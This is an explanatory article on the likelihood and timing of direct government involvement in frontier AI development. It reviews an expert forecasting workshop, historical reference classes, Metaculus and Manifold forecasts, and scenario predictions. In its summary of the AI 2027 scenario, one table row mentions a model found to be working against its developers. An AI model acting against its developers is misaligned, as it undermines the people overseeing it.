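# When governments might join frontier AI development, and whether a late start could still work

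## What it means for a state to take part in frontier AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the work of building them. In late 2026, private companies do almost all of that work. Governments regulate these companies and buy from them, and some forecasters expect a government, usually that of the United States, to eventually take a direct part in building the models. State participation is the general term for any direct government role in frontier development, from paying for access to a model to deciding on training runs and owning the finished system.

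A ministry with a software subscription and a state that runs its own AI laboratory both take part in some sense, but evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. Any forecast of state participation therefore depends on how much involvement counts as taking part.

### Who builds frontier models, and what it takes

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights as it processes enormous quantities of text and other data. Once training ends, anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, copy it or train it further. In practice, a government acquires a model by obtaining its weights.

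Only a handful of companies can produce such a file at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them, all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese laboratories also compete at or near the frontier, but with fewer chips.

Computing power, or compute, is the largest requirement. Because developers use several makes of chip, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 processor, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this measure, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are medians of wide ranges.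 Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between its laboratory and its other uses. One million H100-equivalents is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

The chips used to develop frontier AI need a lot of electricity. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, roughly what 1.5 million American homes use.

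OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A state that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would get the weights and the staff but very few chips, so it would depend on the company's rental contracts for compute.

Anthropic has published the most about what frontier AI development costs, because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that less than a third of that went on serving customers, and that most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of its models.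 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts compute spending for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. Anthropic also has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Its workforce is small relative to this spending. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), citing the same filing, reports 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024.

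A company's managers make decisions about training, subject to whoever controls its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a holding company of the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while an independent trust elects a majority of the directors. To decide on Anthropic's training runs, a state would have to replace, overrule or reach an agreement with the people in those positions.

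### Degrees of participation

The table lists five degrees of participation, ordered by how much say the state gains over whether a model is built and what happens to it afterwards. The examples are hypothetical.

| What the state does | Example | Decides on training? | Acquires the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys access | A ministry pays a developer so that its staff can use a model on the developer's servers | No | No |
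| Tests models before release | A government institute checks whether an unreleased model can help with a cyberattack | No | No |
| Gives security help | An intelligence agency warns a developer about foreign attempts to steal its weights | No | No |
| Holds a veto over training | A president receives reports on a training run and can order the company to stop it | It can stop a run | No |
| Leads a project | A department decides when a training run begins and ends, then takes the weights for government use | Yes | Yes |

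The top three rows are only loosely ordered, because a customer, a tester and a security adviser all learn something about the model but cannot tell the developer what to train. A veto is a bigger step, though its effect depends on what the government can block. A government that can block only a model's release acts after the weights exist, when the developer may already be using the model inside the company.

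States need not move through the table one row at a time, and some of what they do, such as owning shares, falls outside it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the US government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during the second Trump administration, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A similar minority stake in an AI developer would give the state a share of the profits and perhaps some influence, but no authority over a training run and no copy of the weights. General regulation also falls outside the table. Most of the current US measures in the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, such as an evaluation framework and export controls on one developer, set terms for companies that continue to build AI on their own.

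### When a project counts as government-led

For a forecasting workshop, Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, needed a yes-or-no line somewhere in this range, since experts cannot easily put a probability on "more involvement". They call a project government-led if the government does both of the following:

- It decides whether and when development of the model starts and stops.
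- It acquires the final model, and so decides how to deploy it, or whether to deploy it at all.

A government decides on training if it has the official authority to start and stop the run, even if a private company chooses the data and technical settings and carries out all the work. To acquire the model, the government must have a copy that it is free to use as it sees fit, though a contractor may keep a copy too. Supervising the company's use of the model is not enough.

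Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two cases that do not count as government-led projects. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run and can force a halt if the president worries about safety or security. The president never intervenes, and the company finishes the model and deploys it. This case does not qualify because the government had power over the training but never acquired the model. In the second, the government has no part in training, but a law requires any company whose model turns out to have certain militarily important characteristics to hand over a copy. The government then has the model's weights, but it did not control the model's development.

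The two cases combined could qualify as a government-led project. A state might thus arrive at one through two separate laws, one on halting dangerous training runs and one on sharing militarily important models, without founding a laboratory or announcing a project. It is less clear whether an unused power to stop a run satisfies the paper's condition on training. The paper faults the White House example only for the missing acquisition, which suggests that it does, but the condition as worded also covers starting a run.

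They require both because AI can do harm during development as well as after deployment, so a government with only one of the two powers misses a large part of the problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which analyzes a US project under direct government control, lists among its priorities the freedom to turn away from rapid development if evidence suggests it cannot proceed safely. Only a government with authority over training has that freedom. A government that receives only the finished weights can lock them away, but by then the developer has built the model and may have kept a copy.

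The definition is strict, as the paper says. A government that buys or seizes a model after a company has finished it does not count as taking part in development, even if it then controls the model completely.

### Five forms of a government-led project

A government can meet both conditions through quite different arrangements, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney sort into five types. They treat "the project" as running from the start of training, through any later refinement, until the system reaches the milestone in question.

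- In a government-led consortium, the state coordinates two or more laboratories in one centralised project. It does not matter who owns them: a state laboratory, a nationalised one and a private contractor working together still form a consortium, and so do several companies that the state merges into one.
- With a single private contractor, one company voluntarily signs a contract with the government and does the work from beginning to end. The contract may follow a competitive tender or grow out of a looser partnership.
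- In a government laboratory, the whole project takes place in one laboratory that a government agency mostly owns, or whose management or board consists mostly of officials. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would qualify, since the US Department of Energy owns it, even though a private partner operates it.
- Nationalisation midway means that the project begins at one private laboratory and a government laboratory completes it. The state may take over the whole company, only the project's team and equipment, or just the half-trained weights.
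- Under legal compulsion, the government uses a legal instrument to force one company to develop the system, and the work stays in that company. The obvious instrument in the United States is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give priority to, or compel, production needed for national defence.

How some cases are classified depends on timing. If a state nationalises a developer before the decisive training run begins, the project counts as a government laboratory. If it does so during the run, the case counts as nationalisation midway. If it does so only after the model is finished, the project does not count as government-led.

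The distinction between contract and compulsion is finer, and depends on whether the law forced the company into the original contract. A company that signs because officials pressured it, without a legal order, counts as a contractor. So does one that signs willingly, even if the government later uses the Defense Production Act to give the contract priority over other orders.

A defence department, an intelligence agency or a civilian body such as the Department of Energy could run any of the five forms. The authors treat which part of the government is in charge as a separate question, and they look for the organisation that makes most of the decisions on training and deployment.

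### AIR-10, AGI and late entry

"Advanced AI" is too vague to forecast, so the same authors defined a milestone called AIR-10, short for a tenfold multiplier on AI research and development. An AI system reaches AIR-10 when it makes leading research teams' progress on algorithms and new model designs ten times faster. The definition excludes work on better hardware and the engineering of large training runs.

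In principle, an experiment could settle whether a system is an AIR-10. It would randomly assign research teams to work either for ten weeks without any post-2022 AI or for one week with the candidate system. Judges would then rate the results without knowing which team produced which. If the one-week teams did as well as the ten-week teams, the system would qualify. Anderson-Samways and Delaney concede that nobody may ever run this test, in which case a panel of experts would have to judge from whatever data exist.

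Measures of code output can be mistaken for measures of how fast research is advancing. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports the company's claims that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the slow part of research is choosing good experiments or waiting for results, a team can write 45 times as much code and make discoveries only somewhat faster.

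AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a broader milestone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. Many people use the term for something less capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), for instance, uses it for a system that makes a decade of human progress on algorithms in less than a year, which is close to AIR-10. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do most other jobs. But AGI in the broader sense may follow AIR-10 within a few years, since faster AI research could produce the missing abilities.

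Late entry means that a state begins to take part only when AGI or AIR-10 is thought to be months or a few years away. Since nobody knows when either milestone will come, a government can only judge how late it is by its best estimate. A state can also be early in one respect and late in another. For example, it may have gained knowledge by testing models for years, but still be late to running a project if it first tries to direct a training run six months before AIR-10.

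### Whether, when, and with whom

Whether states join frontier AI development depends on how much participation counts as joining. Almost any government that uses AI will buy access to a frontier model, but far fewer could lead a project to build one.

Whether a state takes part is easy to confuse with when it does. The workshop question was about the first AIR-10 system, so a government that took over a company one month after the company reached AIR-10 would count as a "no", as would a government that never got involved. Someone could therefore think a "yes" very unlikely and still be nearly certain that states will eventually control frontier AI.

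Governments can also enter alone or jointly. A multilateral AGI project is a project to build AGI that several governments sponsor and oversee together. Joint oversight is the harder condition to meet. Foreign investors or data centres abroad do not make a project multilateral if one country's officials or companies take all the decisions. Separate US and Chinese government projects would not be multilateral either, even though two governments would have entered. Forethought compares four options: a multilateral project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, a US-only government project, a global project under the United Nations, and regulated private development. Governments would have entered in the first three, so asking only whether states will take part does not distinguish between them, although a single government would hold the weights in the US-only project.

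## How likely experts think a government-led project is

The most careful estimate so far comes from a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. On average, the workshop's 11 participants gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project will build and acquire the first AIR-10, an AI system that makes algorithmic research ten times faster. Their estimates were conditional on AIR-10 first appearing in the United States by the end of 2035. Earlier numbers came from forecasting websites, and earlier written analyses relied on their authors' intuitions.

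### How the workshop worked

Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy who had worked in places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA, a Department of Energy laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies. They kept the group small because research on expert forecasting finds little gain in accuracy beyond 6 to 12 people. The sample was not random, since they found some of the candidates through their own professional networks and most of the people they invited did not take part.

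The workshop followed a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question, see each other's answers and then answer again. Delphi pushes the group towards a consensus. IDEA does not, and the organisers preferred it because they thought a consensus on this question would be implausible and would give a false sense of certainty. The session took three hours online:

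1. A professional forecaster trained the group to express uncertainty as a range. For practice, participants guessed the range in which a forecasting website's current probability would fall, for example on whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2026.
2. The organisers went through the definitions and cleared up edge cases.
3. Each participant privately entered forecasts and reasons.
4. The organisers revealed all the forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
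5. Participants saw data on who had developed comparable technologies in the past, and could revise again.
6. A facilitator from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, led a discussion of the disagreements.
7. Participants gave their final forecasts, which the organisers averaged.

Since everyone commits to a number before anyone speaks, a confident participant cannot anchor the rest of the group.

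For the main question, participants assumed that the first AIR-10 appears in the United States before the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a government-led project, under the strict two-part test, had produced it. AIR-10 counts as developed in the US if the main decision-makers are American people or companies, or if an American entity owns the intellectual property, even if the data centres are abroad. The forecast therefore excludes futures in which AIR-10 comes after 2035, never comes, or comes first in another country. The organisers chose 2035 because nearer scenarios matter more for current policy and forecasting is easier while the world still resembles today's.

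Participants also gave a 90% interval around each probability. The organisers told them to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's probability. A wide interval means the participant thinks better information could change the probability a lot.

### What the participants estimated

The average interval around the 34% ran from 11% to 61%. The professional forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Each group had only five or six people, so one person could shift its average by several points, and the gap is weak evidence that the two professions disagree.

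Participants also split their forecast among the five forms that a government-led project could take.

| Who builds and acquires the first AIR-10 | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised midway through the project | 4% |
| Company under legal compulsion | 3% |
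| **Any government-led project** | **34%** |

The consortium and the contractor together account for 23 of the 34 points. Participants thought a government in charge would be much more likely to work with existing companies than to seize one or build the system in its own laboratory.

The other 66% covers every weaker form of government participation and takeovers of finished models, as well as the government staying out. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner (2025), says that the exercise confirmed a second Manhattan Project was not feasible. But the participants gave a government-led project a one-in-three chance, and their favourite form was the consortium, for which the report gives the Manhattan Project as a model.

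If the government leads the project, participants put the chance that the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency would control it at 46%. The forecasters averaged 40% and the policy experts 53%. Four participants argued that national security would be the main reason for having a project at all, so a security agency would be the natural choice to run it. Three pointed to the Department of Defense's large budget and the bipartisan support for its spending. However, one participant noted that the Department of Energy has more high-performance computing, and another thought that military control might exclude foreign nationals, who make up a substantial part of the leading laboratories' staff.

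The discussion changed few minds. Participants' first forecasts predicted their last ones with an R² of 0.9, so the initial differences between people account for about 90% of the variation in their final forecasts. R² would also be perfect if all 11 had raised their forecasts by ten points, but the report says that revisions were fairly small on average. People did not become more certain overall, as the average interval was 49 points wide at the start and 50 at the end. The two participants with the lowest forecasts became less certain, and one of them went from an interval of 2 to 16% to one of 0 to 35%.

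Anderson-Samways and Delaney tried three other statistical methods of combining the answers, and none changed the results dramatically. The choice of method therefore matters much less than whether these 11 people can forecast a government-led project at all. Good forecasters have a proven record of predicting events up to about a year ahead. The evidence for longer forecasts is thin, and some of it comes from slow-moving variables that behave quite differently from a government's decision to take over an AI project.

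### The reasons on each side

Participants' main reason for expecting a government-led project was national security. Three thought it would become more likely if China seemed to be matching or overtaking the United States in AI. One noted that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Another argued that the US government has historically been deeply involved in risky new technologies, though one participant observed that it has led fewer such projects since the Cold War.

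More participants gave reasons against:

- Four expected the government to play a supporting role and let companies lead, because of pro-market principles or because it lacks the expertise.
- Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had carried out any plan to build it.
- Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone had built it and its strategic importance was clear.
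- One doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with the leading companies.
- One thought that officials might not notice AIR-10 at all, and would react only to later milestones.

The last point comes from the choice of milestone. A system that speeds up research on algorithms has no obvious public effect when it is finished, unlike one that can design a weapon. One participant wrote, "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention." Someone who accepts this argument could give a low probability of a government-led project for AIR-10 and a much higher one for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

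Much of the disagreement is about whether officials will become alarmed early enough. Fast progress gives a government more reason to act but less time to do it. A forecaster should put the probability well above 34% if they expect alarm years before AIR-10, and well below 34% if they expect it only in the final months.

The same considerations explain the ranking of the five forms. Four participants liked the consortium because the government would not have to pick one company and could use expertise from several. One added that a consortium might need only coordination, whereas most other forms would need Congress to approve enormous spending. The consortium's lead also comes partly from its broad definition, which covers any project with two or more laboratories. Two participants doubted that rival companies could work together effectively, and one thought a consortium would be especially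 hard to set up if AIR-10 came soon.

Using a single contractor avoids the problem of coordinating rival companies. Companies might also welcome a contract, because they are already trying to build AIR-10 and the contract would give them funding and some legal protection. They might also fear that refusing would lead to harsher measures later. But the government would then have to choose one company over the others, and Congress would have to fund the contract.

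Participants rated the government laboratory low, and four of them explained that these laboratories are far behind industry in computing power and, above all, in talent. The state could get around this by banning AGI research at private companies and hiring the people who lost their jobs.

Two participants thought the government would be more likely to take over a company after seeing impressive results from a finished model than during a training run, because officials might not realise while the model was still training that it would be an AIR-10. Another warned that employees might resign in protest if the government nationalised their company midway.

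Legal compulsion came last in the workshop, at 3%. Three participants saw no political support for it, and two pointed out that there is little need to compel companies to build what they are already racing to build. But five said it would become more likely as a quick reaction if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. More participants gave this reason than any other in the workshop.

### What past technologies suggest

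A reference class is a set of past cases similar to the one being forecast, which forecasters use to get a starting probability. If governments led half of the comparable projects, 50% is a reasonable place to start before considering what is special about AI. Deciding which projects are comparable is difficult. The workshop used 35 American innovations, sorted into five classes.

| Reference class | What it includes | Share led by the US government |
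|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies with many uses and effects across the economy | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Difficult technologies that a serious field was explicitly trying to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Past AI developments | Highly cited and historically significant American AI models | 23% |

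AIR-10 plausibly belongs in all five, and each has different implications. A government project is less likely for a technology that many industries will pay for, because it attracts private investors, and more likely for one that is very difficult or expensive, because that can put them off.

Participants could weight the classes by relevance in an interactive tool. With equal weights, the tool gives a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval of 21 to 88%. This is higher than the 52% plain average of the five percentages because the tool uses a linear regression. The regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that the government led a project, then uses those effects to predict the result for AIR-10. The interval is very wide because the regression has only 35 cases from which to estimate five effects.

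Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts after seeing these data, and those who named a class mostly mentioned megaprojects. The group still finished 25 points below the tool's figure. Several of their reasons concern how AI differs from the historical cases: private companies already lead, they employ most of the talent, and there may be only a few years left. The past AI class best reflects this situation, and it also has the lowest share.

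The megaproject figure deserves less weight than its size suggests. Governments lead most megaprojects partly because few private actors can pay for them. But 0.1% of US GDP is now roughly $30 billion, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If companies can finance AIR-10 themselves, its cost is a much weaker reason to expect the state to lead.

A different count of past inventions gives lower rates. It covers 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023, with some cases counted as fractions. Its test is looser, requiring only that the US government could make at least half of the important decisions on development and deployment. The government met this test in 7.7 cases, or 28%. The rate was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19% in other years.

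Cost makes a difference here too. Eight of the innovations would cost over a billion dollars today if they took up the same share of GDP as they did at the time. The US government controlled three of them, or 38%, compared with 24% of the cheaper ones. Someone who thinks AGI will be more like the expensive projects can count each of those three times:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31%

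The 38% is close to the workshop's 34%, but largely by coincidence. The count includes foreign inventions such as the automobile, which the US government had little chance of controlling, while the workshop assumed that AIR-10 would be American. The count also has only eight expensive cases, so reclassifying one would change the 38% by more than 12 points. The result also depends heavily on which moment counts as the invention. The count treats the aeroplane as a private invention because of the Wright brothers, although the government directed much of the industry during the Second World War. By the same standard, AI would already count as private because academics invented neural networks long ago, and nothing a government does now could change that.

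### What forecasting platforms say

Forecasting websites give lower probabilities than the workshop. The closest match to the workshop's question is Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI...* (2021), which is about whether that group will belong to a government project. Metaculus combines volunteers' forecasts. The combined forecast was 10% in early 2025 and 11% in late October 2026, when Metaculus also showed an 87% chance that the group would be part of a for-profit corporation.

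The 13% that Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite comes from a separate question about "transformative AI". In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) gave the government a 15% chance and for-profit groups a 76% chance. The site collects a separate forecast for each type of group, so the six answers add up to 106%. Scaling them down to total 100% gives the government about 14%.

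Wording does not explain why the Metaculus figures are so much lower. On its face, the AGI question should get a higher probability than the workshop's question, since it covers every government, has no 2035 deadline, and doesn't require the government to both control training and acquire the model. AGI will also probably come after AIR-10, which gives governments more time. It seems that either the two groups of forecasters disagree about how likely governments are to step in, or one group thought about it more carefully.

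The stability of the Metaculus forecast is not strong evidence either. The number of forecasters on the AGI question rose only from 94 to 97 between October 2025 and October 2026, so the forecast may be stable just because few people revisited it. Small differences between Metaculus forecasts also mean little. In December 2024, the site gave a 12% chance that a nationalised organisation would develop the first AGI. A few months later, it gave 10% for a government project, even though a nationalised developer would almost always count as one.

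On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the probabilities are higher and less consistent. In Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, traders put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 21% in February 2026, down from 37% in November 2024. Meanwhile, the chance that a top US laboratory would be nationalised by 2030 rose. It was 42% in January 2025, according to a figure listed beside Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, and 65% in June 2026, according to CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*. Both trends could be reasonable, because the government might nationalise other companies instead of OpenAI. But only 39 people had made a forecast on the second question.

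The definition affected estimates even more on Manifold than in the workshop. In September 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave a 78% chance of "soft nationalization" of some frontier company by 2030, and 47% for "hard nationalization". Only nine people were trading, so both figures are weak evidence of how likely nationalization is.

No structured survey from 2026 seems to have repeated the workshop's question, and most of the available opinions come from people with a stake in the answer. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Altman knows a lot about OpenAI's dealings with officials, but he also has reasons to play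 down the possibility, since the government might take over his company.

For the strict definition, the workshop's 34% is better supported than the platforms' figures, because the workshop's participants used precise definitions and some had worked inside the US government. The Metaculus forecast, the professional forecasters' 28% and the private sector's dominance of past AI development are still reasons to lean towards the lower half of the workshop's interval.

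### Turning the estimate into a chance by 2035

The workshop's numbers can be multiplied to answer narrower questions. If there is a 34% chance that the first AIR-10 comes from a government-led project, and a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project, the chance of both is:

0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16, or 16%

Multiplying two averages can mislead if people who gave high answers to one question also gave high answers to the other. The policy experts did give higher answers than the forecasters to both. But doing the calculation separately for each group gives 21% for the experts and 11% for the forecasters, which again average 16%.

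The 16% still assumes that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. Removing that assumption means multiplying the 16% by the chance that it holds, which the workshop did not estimate. The table shows the result for a few assumed values of that chance.

| Assumed chance that AIR-10 first appears in the US by 2035 | A US government-led project builds it by then | A military or intelligence project builds it by then |
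|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 60% | 20% | 9% |
| 80% | 27% | 13% |

Respectable forecasts support quite different rows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI by 2050. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. Neither is a forecast of AIR-10, which could come years before AGI, or of which country will be first. Still, someone who trusts the survey should probably use one of the lower rows, and someone who trusts Metaculus should probably use the highest.

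Even the results in this table do not give the total chance of a government-led project. A government may well lead the project if AIR-10 comes in 2040 or comes first in China, but the workshop's question did not cover these cases.

### Why none of these figures is a forecast of a date

The workshop asked who would build AIR-10, and used 2035 only to limit which futures participants should consider. A 34% answer is therefore compatible with very different views about when a government would be likely to lead the project. Suppose AIR-10 is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034. One person might think the government has a 34% chance of leading the project in either year. Another might put it at 10% in 2028, because there is too little time, and 58% in 2034. Both would answer 34%, but they disagree about how likely a government-led project is in the next two years.

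The figure also doesn't show when the government would join. The project counts only if the government controls training from some point before AIR-10 is finished, which could be five years or five months earlier. If the government launches an enormous project in 2027 but a private company finishes AIR-10 first, the answer is "no".

Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* Their median answer was 22 November 2027 in October 2025, and a year later it had moved only to 19 February 2028. The range around the newer date starts in July 2026, more than three months before Metaculus showed that range, so some of the forecasts behind it are probably out of date.

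The median launch date is still nearly three years before the site's median date for the first general AI system. If the same people had answered all of these questions, they would expect a government to launch a large AGI project before that system exists, but they would think a company will most likely build the system first.

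## Predictions of when governments will step in, and what would trigger it

Several writers have tried to explain what would make a government act, which a probability or a median date does not show. They describe what officials would notice, how they would react and, in two cases, roughly when this would happen.

### A US project by 2027 or 2028

The best-known prediction is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He describes this sequence:

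1. AI improves in large, visible steps. By 2025 or 2026 it beats people with PhDs at problem-solving, and by 2027 or 2028 it starts to automate software engineering and other office jobs on a wide scale.
2. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close.
3. Something frightens Washington. A model might help a novice make a biological weapon or hack critical systems on its own, or officials might discover Chinese spies in the leading laboratories.
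4. In 2026 or 2027, officials start to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
5. By 2028 at the latest, the leading companies agree to merge their efforts, Congress approves trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner thinks the government probably won't employ the researchers directly. He compares the arrangement he expects to the Department of Defense's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies. This could count as a government-led consortium, though he says only that the government would be "at the helm".

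He relies on two precedents. In early 2020, American officials were slow to take Covid seriously, but within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Albert Einstein warned the president about it in 1939, and the government set up a committee that, after months of waiting, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. The full-scale project began in December 1941.

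Covid shows that Congress can approve enormous sums quickly once a danger is obvious. But shutting businesses and sending out money is easier than taking charge of a research project. The atomic bomb is the closer comparison. The US government took about two years to go from being warned about such a weapon to running a full-scale project, even though war had already broken out in Europe.

Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable but leaves its timing open. He says officials might understand what is happening a couple of years in advance, or only in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly building better AI systems. As one reason the project is inevitable, he argues that the government would obviously step in if a company built superintelligence tomorrow. It probably would, but the project would not count as government-led because a private company would already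 have built the system. Someone can therefore accept this argument and still agree with the workshop's 34%.

### A month-by-month scenario

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a fictional history of the next few years, intended as a prediction. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from over 100 readers. The leading American developer is an invented company called OpenBrain. The US government gets more involved as follows:

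| Date in the scenario | What the US government does | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Department of Defense gives OpenBrain more contracts for cyber operations, data analysis and research | The models are useful, though procurement rules slow their adoption |
| Early February 2027 | The president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but only adds security requirements to its contract | OpenBrain presents a model that is almost as good as the best human hackers |
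| Later in February 2027 | Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team | China steals the model's weights |
| May 2027 | Staff who work on OpenBrain's models must get security clearances within two months | Officials think AGI is close and worry about leaks |
| August 2027 | The government wiretaps employees, restricts OpenBrain's internet connections and plans how to seize rivals' data centres if the US lead is in danger | AI systems now do most of the research on AI |
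| October 2027 | Officials join OpenBrain's leaders on a committee that oversees the company | A whistleblower leaks evidence that the newest model is working against its developers |

The government in *AI 2027* gains a lot of influence this way, but it doesn't lead the development of AIR-10, so the scenario doesn't meet the workshop's strict definition of a government-led project. In June 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research ten times faster, which is AIR-10 or very close to it. OpenBrain is still a private company with a defence contract at that point. The oversight committee comes four months later, and even then its officials share control with the company's leaders.

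*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model internally, and by the end of 2027 senior officials rely on its successor for advice. The government intervenes more in the "slowdown" ending. TBPN Digest's summary, *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), describes the United States centralising computing power and bringing outside overseers into OpenBrain.

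China's government enters earlier and more forcefully than the American one. In mid-2026 it starts to nationalise the country's AI research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by one company. By August 2027 that company uses almost all of China's AI computing power, but this is only 10% of the world's total, compared with 70% for American companies. China has more reason to centralise because it is behind, but centralising doesn't increase its total supply of chips.

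Each date in the scenario is much less certain than the table suggests. The authors thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. A long chain of specific events is also unlikely to happen exactly as written, even if each is plausible.

In July 2025, AI 2027 also moved its median date for a superhuman coder (an AI better than the best human programmers and much cheaper) back by a year and a half, while keeping 2027 as a serious possibility. In November, its authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians had been somewhat later. A December note gives Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder at the time of publication as 2030. In the scenario, the US government mostly reacts to new AI abilities, so slower progress would delay its steps too. Moving everything back by 18 months would put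 the oversight committee in April 2029.

### Soft nationalization

A third prediction, also from 2024, is called soft nationalization. The government would tighten its control over private laboratories one measure at a time as its security concerns grow, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. The prediction doesn't include a timetable.

Early measures might include contracts, regular inspections and security clearances for staff. Later, companies might need permission for large training runs, or have to accept officials on their boards. The United States has taken similar steps in other industries. Its nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In 2008, officials replaced the chief executives of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in 2009 the Treasury took a majority stake in General Motors.

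There are three reasons to expect gradual control. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, so they would worry that a takeover would slow progress. Taking over a laboratory such as Google DeepMind would also be very difficult, legally and financially, because it is integrated into a company worth trillions of dollars. Finally, the government may not need to own a company to get what it wants, since it can impose security rules to guard against espionage and commission a model for military use.

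*AI 2027* fits this description quite well. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary, describes the government pushing companies into "more of a defense-contractor-like relationship" without fully nationalising them. Aschenbrenner makes the same comparison, but differs mainly in expecting the leading companies to merge, a single national effort to form, and the change to come all at once.

Soft nationalization is a more cautious prediction, but it is harder to prove wrong. Almost any new contract or rule could count as a step towards it, and without a deadline, more steps could always follow. A threshold, such as whether officials can stop a training run, would make it easier to test. A gradual process could also end in a government-led project. But each measure takes time to negotiate or pass, so if AI progress suddenly accelerates, the state might have only the first few in place when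 AGI arrives.

### What could prompt a government to act

These accounts draw on much the same triggers. Each of them could fail to work, or work too late.

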